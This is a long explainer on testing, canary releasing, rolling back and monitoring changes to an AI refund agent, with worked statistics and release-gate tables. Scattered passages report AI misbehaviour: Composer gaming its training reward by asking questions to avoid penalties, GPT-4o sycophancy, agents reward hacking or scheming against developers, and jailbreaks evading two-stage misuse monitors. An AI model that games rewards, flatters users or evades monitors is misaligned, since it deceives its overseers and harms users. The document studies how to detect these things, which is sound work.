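3. **Set the limits.** For each measure, a statistical test checks whether the canary's values differ from the other group's by more than chance, as Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains. The results produce a score, and the suggested limits are 75, below which the canary stops at once, and 95, which the final score must reach. One bad result can disappear among several good ones, so a critical measure needs the power to stop the release alone.
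4. **Wait.** Amazon typically waits at least an hour after installing a change on the smallest possible unit, such as one server, and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* adds that the wait also depends on traffic, for example at least 100 requests to a particular function. A quiet night therefore doesn't count as a success.
5. **Reverse automatically.** Uber's system returns to the last good version if errors, delays or processor use exceed their limits.

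The usual measures come from ordinary software and would miss many faults in an agent. When the refund agent refunds the wrong headphones, its reply is fast and contains no error code. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, points out that a new model or prompt is rarely clearly "working" or "broken", because some replies may improve while others get worse. The shop should add measures such as refunds per thousand conversations and the share of conversations that end with a request for a human. Uber, which is extending its practices to agents, names policy compliance and hallucination rates as measures.

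The waiting period also has to suit the product. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour canary could not have revealed it. Anthropic has since promised "soak periods" for changes that might make Claude Code less intelligent, so that it can watch each change before releasing it further.

Evidence of how much canaries help is limited. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley, one of whom worked at Waze and the other at Google Cloud. That estimate is for ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canaries for models whose inputs are changing. For example, a canary during a holiday sale compares the two versions on customers who may differ from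 those in January.

### How many sessions a canary needs

Suppose 0.5% of sessions with a popular AI assistant lead to a complaint, and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.7%. It accepts a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and wants 90% power. The formula for comparing two versions gives

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.007 × 0.993) / 0.002²,

or about 25,500 sessions in each group. If the assistant has one million sessions a day, a 1% canary collects 10,000 a day and needs about two and a half days. A second 1% group, on the old version, provides the comparison.

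In that time the worse version would cause about 50 extra complaints. After a full release it would cause 2,000 a day.

The company could finish sooner by comparing the canary with all the traffic on the old version. It would then know the old version's complaint rate almost exactly, and about 12,400 canary sessions would be enough, which would take a day and a quarter to collect. But the groups would no longer match in the way Spinnaker recommends. This mismatch matters less for measuring complaints about the content of replies than for measuring delays.

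Frequent releases leave less time for each canary. If the company released a new version every five hours, a 1% canary would collect about 2,100 sessions, enough to reliably detect only a rise to about 1.4%. Detecting a rise to 0.7% in five hours would require about 12% of traffic.

Small companies have a harder time detecting changes in the complaint rate because they have fewer conversations. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, even an equal split between the versions would take about five months to detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.7%. In one month it could detect a doubling to 1%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. With 10% of traffic for 48 hours, the shop would see about 67 conversations and would expect no complaints, whether or not the prompt was worse. The shop needs to measure a more frequent event,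 such as transfers to staff, and rely more on its tests before release.

These figures assume a single test at the end rather than a sequential test. They also assume that two and a half days represent the whole week, which may be false if weekend users behave differently.

### Keeping users in one group and splitting the results

Each user should stay with one version for the whole test. Suppose the new refund agent asks a customer for a photo of the broken headphones, and the customer returns later with the photo. If the old version answers, it may not know why the customer sent it, and any complaint counts against the wrong version. Assigning a version to each message separately would also expose far more people to the new version. With a 1% chance per message, about 6% of six-message conversations would include at least one reply from it.

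A simple method is to calculate the group from the customer's account number, so each customer always gets the same version. Including the release number in the calculation selects different customers for each release, so nobody has to be in every canary.

Keeping each user in one group concentrates any harm on fewer people, as it did when Anthropic's sticky routing gave some users one bad reply after another. It also makes the sessions less independent, so the test needs more of them. If each user has five sessions and a user's sessions have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many sessions, or about 35,700 per group.

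The company should also split the results by platform, language and type of session. Suppose the new version is worse only in Spanish, which accounts for 5% of sessions, and complaints there rise from 0.5% to 4.5%. The overall complaint rate then rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, an increase that takes two and a half days to detect. In the Spanish sessions alone, the increase is large enough to detect with roughly 260 sessions per group, which a 1% canary collects in about half a day.

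Without such a split, Anthropic's Claude Code faults together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, because each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. A separate category for resumed sessions would have been useful.

### What real users reveal

**Real load** exposes delays and conflicts that don't appear in a quiet test environment. Google advises including busy hours in the canary period and giving the canary a share of the servers that matches its share of users. With 1% of users on 10% of the servers, the canary's servers would never be busy. Even with matching shares, a canary can still miss overload in systems that both versions use. If the new refund agent looks up twice as many orders as the old one, a 1% canary adds only 1% to the load on the order database, while a full release doubles it.

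**Real state** includes year-old chats, half-finished refunds and records that an employee has edited by hand. Few invented databases contain all of these.

Real users also find new uses for a product and react in ways that a simulation doesn't predict. Jackson and colleagues write that it is much easier to simulate the computer on which Composer works than the person directing it. Part of Composer's training reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such a question can look sensible in any one conversation, but Cursor found the fault through monitoring. It changed the reward because the share of replies with edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

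A canary can easily miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions would occur about ten times a day after full release, but it has only about a 23% chance of appearing in the canary's 25,500 sessions.

Some harms take longer to detect than a canary release lasts. A customer who receives the wrong refund may notice it on a bank statement weeks later, and a user's emotional reliance on a chatbot may grow over months. The company could keep a small group of users on an older version for longer, for comparison, but they would miss the new version's improvements.

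Some faults please users, as sycophancy did in OpenAI's A/B test. To catch such faults, the team has to measure both whether customers were happy and whether the agent followed the rules.

A canary can also miss a slow drift over several releases, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-4o. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing a new version's most important abilities with those of a fixed reference version, and requiring a separate test before anyone replaces that reference. The proposal has a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, but Lonkar has not tried it on a real agent.

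### Why going back can be hard

The fastest rollback uses two complete copies of the system, one with each version. Engineers switch traffic to the new copy and switch it back if the new copy fails. Google points out that this takes twice the resources. If all traffic moves at once, the team also has to compare the new version with the old one over different periods, so it can mistake a change in customers for an effect of the release.

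A rollback can cause errors if the new version has **changed the database**. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a version that starts compressing the data it saves. The old version can't read compressed data, so rolling back would break the service. AWS has found that changes to the format or timing of the data programs exchange are the most common reason a team can't roll back.

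AWS avoids this problem by making the change in two releases. Suppose the shop wants to store refund reasons as codes instead of text. The first release can read both forms but still writes text. The second starts writing codes, and if it fails, the shop can return to the first. The shop can't safely return to the original version, which can't read codes, so AWS usually waits a few days between the two releases. AWS also tests the whole process in a test environment by upgrading half the servers, then all of them, and then going back.

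**Saved conversations** remain after a new version is rolled back. If the new refund agent told a customer that the limit is 60 days, the old agent will read that statement in the chat history and may honour or contradict it. The shop should label each message and stored memory with the version that produced it, so that staff can find the affected conversations.

Lonkar notes that rolling back an agent's configuration cannot reverse what the agent has already done outside the system. If a canary version has sent $4,000 to customers who were not entitled to it, restoring the old version only prevents further losses. The shop can limit the loss beforehand by giving the canary a lower refund limit or having an employee approve its payments. Approval makes the test less realistic, because customers wait longer and the employee corrects some of the mistakes the shop wants to count.

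**Retired models** can make the old version unavailable. The shop rents its model from a supplier. If the supplier withdraws the old model a week after the shop has moved to the new one, the shop can restore its old prompt and tools but not the agent it tested. The shop needs to know the withdrawal date before it starts the canary, and it should have a tested fallback for after that date, even if that only means switching off the refund tool and sending customers to staff.

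## What can runtime monitoring detect, and how soon?

After a full release, no customers remain on the old version for comparison, so runtime monitoring has to compare the refund agent with its own past behaviour, written rules or a grader's judgement. Monitoring is also the shop's main way to notice changes made outside its own pipeline, such as an update to the supplier's model.

Companies have not yet settled on how to monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found no trusted standards for methods or tools, and one participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report collects problems but does not measure how many companies monitor their systems or how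 well they do it.

### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | Usual speed | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health, such as errors and delays | Minutes | The order lookup keeps timing out | The agent promptly refunds the wrong headphones |
| Shifts in inputs | Hours to days | A product recall brings questions that the agent's instructions don't cover | The agent starts to ignore the 30-day limit, while customers ask the same things as before |
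| Rule checks on traces | Seconds | The agent refunds one pair of headphones twice | The agent refunds the wrong pair, within every limit |
| Graders on sampled conversations | Hours to days | The agent promises a refund it cannot issue | The agent repeats a wrong delivery date from an outdated record |
| Fixed test questions sent to the live system | Days | After a supplier's update, the agent stops asking which order the customer means | The agent loses track of the order in chats that resume after an hour |
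| User reports | Hours to weeks | A customer receives 40 cents instead of $40 | A customer receives a refund after 45 days and keeps quiet |
| Later outcomes | Weeks | A refund never reaches the customer's bank account | The agent wrongly refuses a refund, and the customer never comes back |

**Service health** is the easiest signal to monitor because nobody has to judge the content of a reply. Joining the records is harder, since one refund leaves entries in the shop's chat software, on the supplier's servers and at the payment company. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a barrier to monitoring. The shop can put the same identifier on every record it controls, but it can't search its supplier's logs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that nobody has a complete view of a complex system. Its developers can inspect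 the internals, while users often notice failures that didn't occur in controlled tests.

A program can detect **shifts in inputs** by turning each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing this week's embeddings with last month's. A panel covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) said that drift in meaning and in embeddings can cause significant errors in live systems. But a shift only gives the team a place to look and doesn't prove a fault, because a holiday sale also changes what customers ask.

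**Rule checks** run ordinary code on every trace. They give few false alarms if the rule is exact, but they can detect only problems that someone thought to write a rule for.

**Graders** can find faults that no exact rule describes. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models at OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset or annoyed, then judged whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran it and complained that all the data had gone.

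At the shop, irritated replies could help find conversations in which the agent refunded the wrong item, but not those in which it gave refunds after the deadline, because these please the customer. OpenAI uses mood only to find conversations worth examining. It does not train its models to improve users' mood, so it avoids the mistake it made with GPT-4o, which it trained on thumbs-up ratings.

**User reports** depend on who chooses to complain. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The number of complaints also needs to be compared with the amount of use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with self-driving cars, where a company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes even if every mile is equally safe.

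The shop should divide the number of mistakes by the number of chances to make them. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 5 late refunds in November and 12 in January. If 100 customers asked for a late refund in November and 300 did in January, the error rate fell from 5% to 4%. Lin and colleagues also warn that the recording method affects the evidence. If the shop adds a complaint button to its chat window, reports may double even though the agent has not changed.

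**Later outcomes** are often the best evidence, but they usually arrive last. A customer may dispute a refund a month after the conversation, and by then a shop that releases weekly will have put out four more versions. The version labels on the shop's saved messages show which version was at fault.

### Blocking an action or alerting staff

A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens and can stop it, while an alerting monitor lets the action go ahead and notifies staff afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures.

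Blocking prevents the loss, but it delays every customer and stops some legitimate requests. Suppose a grader takes two seconds to check each tool call and stops 1% of legitimate ones. A task with 20 legitimate calls then takes 40 seconds longer, and the chance that the grader interrupts it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The shop can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only the calls that change something. Looking up an order does no harm, so the grader needs to examine only the refund. If the agent pays 2,000 refunds a month and the grader wrongly stops 1% of them, an employee has 20 legitimate refunds to clear. That takes under two hours at five minutes each.

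An alert does not delay anyone, but the money may be gone before an employee reads it. Alerts suit faults that staff can reverse, such as a wrong promise in a chat, and faults that appear only as a pattern over many conversations. Exact rules, such as the $100 limit, should block the action, because code can check them almost instantly.

For refunds, the shop can also have the agent confirm the request immediately and hold the payment in a queue for an hour. Customers already expect to wait several days for the money, so a slow and careful monitor can stop a payment without making the customer wait in the chat. This would not work for an agent that unlocks a door or deletes a file on request, because the user needs the result at once.

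### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose an assistant has one million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 95 harmful conversations a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

If 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 95 of them and flags 1% of the rest will raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 0.9%, are real. At five minutes per alert, reading them all takes 841 hours, a day's work for about 105 people.

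A second review stage can increase the share of alerts that are real. If a slower, more capable grader read the full trace behind each alert, kept 90% of the real cases and rejected 98% of the false ones, the ratio of real to false alerts would rise 45-fold.

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
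| After the first monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

Three people can now read the remaining alerts in a day, but the combined system misses 14 or 15 harmful conversations a day, up from five. The second grader checks only about 1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first monitor, it only doubles the total bill.

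The calculation assumes that the second grader is as accurate on flagged conversations as on ordinary ones. This is optimistic, because the second grader may well make the same mistake as the first monitor on a harmless conversation, such as a novelist's questions about poisons. If the second grader rejects only 80% of the false alarms, about 2,000 get through, and 4% of the remaining alerts are real. The shop should measure the second grader's error rate on conversations that the first monitor has flagged.

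Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built such two-stage systems to detect misuse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. The first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The probe adds little computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. When the probe flags something suspicious, a language model examines the text more closely. Anthropic's system checks both questions and answers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while Google's checks only questions, looking for requests for help with hacking. Known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method in Google's study. A company that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal numbers, so the shop would need a small text classifier for the first stage.

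Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. Sheahan tested graders on a collection with a larger share of bad conversations than real traffic has. More capable models did better, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1. That ranking probably holds in live use, but a larger share of the models' alerts would be false.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which an AI auditor caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent earns a good score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. The auditor raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct alerts, so 40% of its alerts were correct. If reward hacking were a tenth as common, the same auditor would raise at least 3,000 false alarms for every 200 correct alerts, and about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

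### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

Some companies can't afford to run language-model graders on every conversation. Sampling saves money but delays detection. Suppose a new fault affects 35 of every 100,000 conversations, close to the rate at which GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator. An assistant with one million conversations a day would then have 350 faulty ones. A 1% sample would include 3.5 of these a day on average, and a grader that catches 80% of them would flag 2.8.

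The grader therefore has about a 94% chance of flagging at least one real case on the first day. But if it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it produces about ten false alarms a day. The fault then raises the average daily count of flags from 10 to about 13, and a count that averages 10 often reaches 13 by chance.

If the team looks only at the count and accepts the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, it needs about 12 days of data to tell that the count has risen. By then the fault has affected more than 4,000 conversations.

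The team could shorten the wait to a little over a day by grading 10% of conversations instead of 1%, at ten times the cost. Reading the alerts would also shorten it and would cost less. One person can read thirteen alerts in about an hour, and would probably notice within two or three days that several describe the same new behaviour, which a count of alerts doesn't show.

Sampling makes little sense for a small company. The shop has 10,000 conversations a month, so a fault at this rate would occur only 3.5 times a month, and a 1% sample would contain one case every two or three years. The shop should grade every conversation and rely on rule checks for the faults it fears most.

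### Detecting a silent update

A supplier may update its model without telling its customers. The shop can check for such changes by sending 100 fixed test questions a day to the live system, with the refund tool connected to a test database. Suppose about ten answers fail on a normal day, typically give or take three, and the average rises to 14 after an update. One day with 14 failures would not be unusual, but a week of them would be cause for concern.

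A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such small excesses. The shop first picks the smallest rise it cares about, say from 10 failures to 13, and takes the midpoint, 11.5. Each day it updates a score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + today's failures − 11.5).

On normal days failures average less than 11.5, so the score keeps returning to zero. A lasting rise in failures makes the score climb, and the shop investigates when it reaches 15. In this example, the supplier updates the model on the night before day 4.

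| Day | Failures | Failures − 11.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 16 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 15 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The chart raises the alarm on day 9, the sixth day with the new model. The score was last at zero on day 3, which suggests the change happened on day 4. If the shop's own records show no edit at that time, the supplier probably made the change.

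With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm less than once a year on average and detects a rise to 13 failures in about ten days. A simpler rule that triggers an alarm on any day with at least 19 failures would typically take more than two weeks to detect the same rise and would give more false alarms.

The chart runs for as long as the product does, whereas Wald's sequential test ends with a pass or a fail. The chart's score can't fall below zero, so months of good results can't push it so low that a new fault would be hidden.

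The shop can keep a second chart to detect unusually low numbers of failures. Even if an update improves the answers to these 100 questions, customers are using a model the shop has never tested, and it may have become worse at something else.

Live measures, such as refunds per thousand conversations, also respond to changes in customers' behaviour. Comparing them with results on the fixed questions helps to separate the causes. If both charts climb, the system has probably changed. If only the live chart climbs, either customers' behaviour has changed or the system has a fault that the 100 questions don't test for. A change in the grader can also cause a climb, so the shop should rule that out before attributing the climb to the agent.

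Fixed test questions are poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a customer who sent 100 test questions a day would have had, on average, fewer than one misrouted a day.

### Monitoring programmes at AI companies

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its employees use. At first the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. In five months it examined tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and many of these came from red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misbehaviour, such as an agent coherently scheming against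 its developers.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. But a low number of alerts can mean either that misbehaviour is rare or that the monitor misses most of it. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported independently, as well as some they had not reported. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy because employees report what they can see, and a subtle fault could escape both them and the monitor.

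Auditing a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag would be a better test. But even if auditors read 3,000 such runs and found nothing wrong, 20 million runs could still contain almost 20,000 missed cases.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's monitoring system as of October 2026: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. In November, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company reported that it monitored most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

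The coding monitor examined actions after the agent took them. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. The base-rate problem would then matter more, because each false alarm would interrupt an employee's work and not just add to a reviewer's list.

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. A customer who reports a broken pair of headphones every month may look honest in each conversation. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety document for that model, lists "actor level enforcement" separately from the conversation monitor among the safeguards against misuse in hacking. The shop could likewise count refunds per customer as well as per conversation.

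### Private conversations and unseen outcomes

A monitor can't find faults in conversations that the company has no right to examine. Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always make the logs anonymous, because the time and details of an agent's actions can identify a person.

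Excluding people also biases the results. If a fault affects only bulk orders and every business customer has opted out, the fault will never appear in the sample, however large it is. A similar limit slowed Anthropic's investigation of its serving faults in 2025.

One answer is to show staff aggregated patterns instead of individual conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does for Claude usage. Its developers acknowledge that there is a trade-off between privacy and detail, and that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended. Aggregation can also delay detection. If a program showed staff a pattern only after finding 50 similar conversations, the fault that appears 3.5 times a day in a 1% sample would stay hidden for about two weeks.

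Rule checks don't require anyone to read the chat. A program can test every refund against the 30-day limit and store only whether it passed. For faults without an exact rule, the shop can ask customers who complain for permission to read their conversations. It can also send invented bulk orders through the live agent to cover the customers who opted out. These methods find different faults, and none replaces reading a random sample of real conversations.

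Some outcomes remain unknown even with full access. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that correct labels for a live system's results are often late, expensive or unobtainable. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may simply shop elsewhere. A blocking monitor adds to the problem, because once it stops a refund, the shop can't see whether the payment would have led to a dispute.

Staff can recover part of this information by reviewing a random sample of the refused and blocked requests. If they reviewed 50 in a month and overturned five, the estimated share of wrong refusals would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. That estimate is too imprecise to show small monthly changes, but it measures a fault that none of the automatic signals record. Each confirmed mistake can also become a replay test for the next version.

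Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating all such monitoring as a statistical problem: a company states a limit and estimates the risk that its system is exceeding it. The company should choose the limit before it sees the data, because a system can meet one standard and fail another. Their example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms were more common for Black defendants, while the developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. The shop's refund agent could likewise stay within a limit on improper payments and exceed one on wrongful refusals in the same month.

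## Which changes should trigger which tests, and who decides?

If the shop ran all of these tests on every edit, a corrected spelling mistake would take weeks to reach customers, but if it ran only the quick checks, a new model could go live in ten minutes. The shop has to match the tests to the change and name someone to make the decision when the results are unclear.

### Three changes to the refund agent

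Suppose the shop plans three changes. The first adds one line to the system prompt, telling the agent to reply in the customer's language. The second adds a tool for partial refunds, so a customer with one broken item can keep the rest of the order. The third replaces the model, because the supplier is withdrawing the old one. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| | One-line prompt edit | Partial-refund tool | Replacement model |
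|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks (10 minutes) | Settings check and 100 short runs | The same, plus code tests of the tool's limits | The same, plus a model-level benchmark |
| Simulated tests | 500 conversations overnight, many in other languages | 500 conversations overnight, some with injected timeouts | 2,000 conversations and a deployment simulation over a weekend |
| Red-teaming | Replay of known attacks | Replay, plus one day of new search | Replay, plus one week of new search by people and programs |
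| Live stage | 20% of customers for three days | Staff approve the first 100 payments | One-week shadow run, then a canary widened over three weeks |
| What stops the release | A significant fall in the pass rate, or any improper refund | Any payment above a limit, or any duplicate | A fall of 3 points or more, or any new critical attack |
| Who decides | Head of support | Head of finance | Head of support, with the security lead's agreement |
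| Time limit | 4 days | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

A test that runs out of time counts as inconclusive, never as a pass.

**The prompt edit** can affect more than the quality of the agent's Spanish, which may be all a developer thinks to check. The filter for personal data may recognise addresses only in English sentences. The agent may also record refund reasons in Spanish that staff can't read, or search for the returns policy in Spanish and find nothing. With 500 conversations for each version, the overnight test can reliably detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to about 84%. The live stage adds about 200 conversations. If 10% of conversations normally end with a transfer to staff, that is enough to detect a rise to about 17%.

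**The partial-refund tool** needs more tests of ordinary code. It must reject a refund of $101 and a second $60 refund on an $80 order. A red-teamer might try to get around the $100 limit by asking for $99 twice. The shop also has to recheck its protection against duplicate payments, because two refunds on one order can now both be legitimate.

The shop would learn little from a shadow run of this tool, because the old version can't make partial refunds to compare against. Staff approval is more useful. If staff approve the first 100 payments without correction, the shop can rule out an error rate above about 3% at 95% confidence.

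**The replacement model** can change any behaviour, so it gets every kind of test. About 2,000 conversations per version are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 87%. The new model may also need different instructions, and the shop reruns the quick checks after each revision. The shop should start at least ten weeks before the supplier withdraws the old model, which leaves time for one failed attempt.

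### Dividing the tests by cost

The quick checks run on every edit, the broader suite runs every night on the day's combined edits, and the expensive searches run before major releases. Suppose a run costs 10 cents, more than the 3 cents in AgentAssay's experiments but far less than its estimate of $5 to $15. The quick checks then cost $10 per edit, the nightly suite costs $50, and a search with 20,000 runs costs $2,000. A team that makes four edits a day would spend $90 a day on the quick checks and the nightly suite, while running everything on every edit would cost over $8,000 a day.

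When the nightly suite tests several edits together, a failure doesn't immediately show which edit caused it. If there were four edits, the team can rerun the suite on a version that contains only the first two. If that version fails, one of those two edits caused the failure, and one more run identifies which. Each rerun needs the full number of conversations, because a smaller sample could give the wrong answer by chance.

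Even a small edit needs some tests of the whole system, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. A one-line instruction that Anthropic added to limit the length of Claude's replies caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, gives a hypothetical hospital example. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm program may then work less well, because its developers tested it with the old estimates.

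The shop's 100 quick runs could therefore cover 20 kinds of request, from lost parcels to stolen cards, with five runs of each. If an edit makes the agent fail half the time on one kind of request, five runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the chance is only 41%, so the shop relies on the nightly suite to find less frequent failures.

### Evidence with an expiry date

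A test result applies only to the version tested. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a register that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. An entry might pair the claim that an agent never pays more than $100 with the test results that support it. Each entry also records the exact model, prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and other settings used in the test, along with an owner, a review date and, optionally, an expiry date.

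The entry also lists the components that the evidence depends on and how important each one is. When a component changes, its importance and the size of the change determine what happens to the evidence:

| Size of the change | Peripheral component | Relevant component | Critical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The evidence stands | The evidence stands | A person checks that it still holds |
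| Minor | The evidence stands | A person checks that it still holds | The team repeats the test |
| Major | A person checks that it still holds | The team repeats the test | The evidence no longer counts |

Until the team repeats a test, the old result can't support new decisions, though it can support an existing approval until a set deadline. When evidence no longer counts, the claim it supported is unresolved again. The team doesn't have to repeat every test. In Srivastava's invented example, which also involves a refund agent, a major model change invalidates the evidence that the system blocks refunds above the limit, but a minor change to the control that keeps customers' data separate leaves that evidence intact.

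The table works less well for the shop's prompt edit. A single added line would probably count as a patch, so evidence for which the prompt is only "relevant" would remain valid, including evidence about the personal-data filter. The shop should judge the size of a prompt edit by the behaviour it could affect rather than its length. Patches can also add up, and Srivastava acknowledges that the table doesn't model this. The shop could set its own limit by repeating the full suite after every ten patches.

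Expiry dates on approvals help with changes that nobody records, such as an unannounced update to the supplier's servers. In R-BED's illustrative defaults, approval lasts at most 90 days for the highest-priority risks and up to a year for the lowest.

There is no evidence yet that R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava writes that "none" of its components "has been empirically validated" and proposes seven studies, which nobody has run. The public software package doesn't include the register, which exists only as a demonstration script for the invented example. It is also unknown whether companies could afford to keep such detailed records. The shop can still adopt the simplest parts by storing the configuration with each result and adding a review date.

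### How an incident becomes a test

Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent in Spanish that the $15 cable of a $90 speaker is broken, and the agent refunds the whole speaker. R-BED divides the response into six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. When money is at stake, the shop should switch off partial refunds to contain the fault before trying to reproduce it.

A developer then removes personal details from the saved conversation and replays it 20 times against a test database. The agent refunds the wrong item in 3 of the runs, so the test can detect the fault.

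After the repair, the shop needs enough clean runs to show that the fault has gone. If the old failure rate was 15%, an unrepaired agent would pass 19 runs in a row less than 5% of the time. But 3 failures in 20 runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and at that rate an unrepaired agent would pass all 19 runs more than half the time. About 100 clean runs would be enough for the lower rate too.

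For serious harms, R-BED requires someone outside the team that wrote the repair to verify it. It also requires the team to change its evaluation in some way before the incident is closed. The shop should add variants with other products, other languages and longer chats, so that developers can't pass by handling one sentence about a speaker cable. It should also stop relying on any earlier evidence that the incident contradicts.

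### Protecting the tests

Developers can fit an agent to its tests without meaning to. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 200 tasks, and each prompt has a true pass rate of 90%. If the prompts' results vary independently, the best one will score about 94% on average by chance. The developer will choose that prompt and expect an improvement, but customers won't see one.

McGregor and Hostetler recommend that a separate verification team keep the final test data and hide it from developers. The team should also limit what it reveals about the scores, because developers can learn from repeated scores without seeing the questions. At the shop, a support manager could keep 200 hidden conversations and report only whether a version passed. Developers would still need an open set of conversations to find and fix faults. If the manager has to reveal a hidden conversation to explain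 a failure, the manager should move it to the open set and replace it with a new one.

Hidden tests also go out of date. McGregor and Hostetler give the example of an image-recognition app that needs new test photos whenever a manufacturer releases a new phone. The shop needs new test conversations when it changes its products or refund policy.

Test jobs need limited credentials (the keys and passwords that let a program use other systems). A test job may run unreviewed code, and in red-teaming it deliberately exposes the agent to hostile text. If the job has the live payment key, a successful attack can send real money. The shop should give each job a key that works only with the test payment service and expires when the job ends. The agent under test should not be able to read the expected answers, change the grader or approve its own release.

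### Who may overrule a gate

A test can be wrong, so someone must be able to overrule it. McGregor and Hostetler describe an invented company that plans to sell an AI device in 30 countries but has data from only one. Its verification team tries to stop sales in the other 29, and managers overrule it because they fear a competitor will launch first. The device does badly in those countries, and the company has to recall it everywhere, including the one where it worked. OpenAI faced a similar choice in real life when it launched its GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts.

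Under R-BED, an exception to its rules needs a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and a failed test still counts as failed. For serious harms, the approver can't be the person responsible for the evaluation or for the business. The shop could follow this by having the head of finance approve exceptions for the support team's changes. Halting a release or switching off the refund tool should be easier than getting an exception, so any employee on duty should be able to do either.

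A partial release doesn't make a known fault acceptable. In Srivastava's example, the agent handles only 5% of support tickets, but the pilot also depends on controls outside the model that block forbidden refunds. Without those controls, the 5% limit would reduce the number of customers harmed but wouldn't protect anyone in the pilot.

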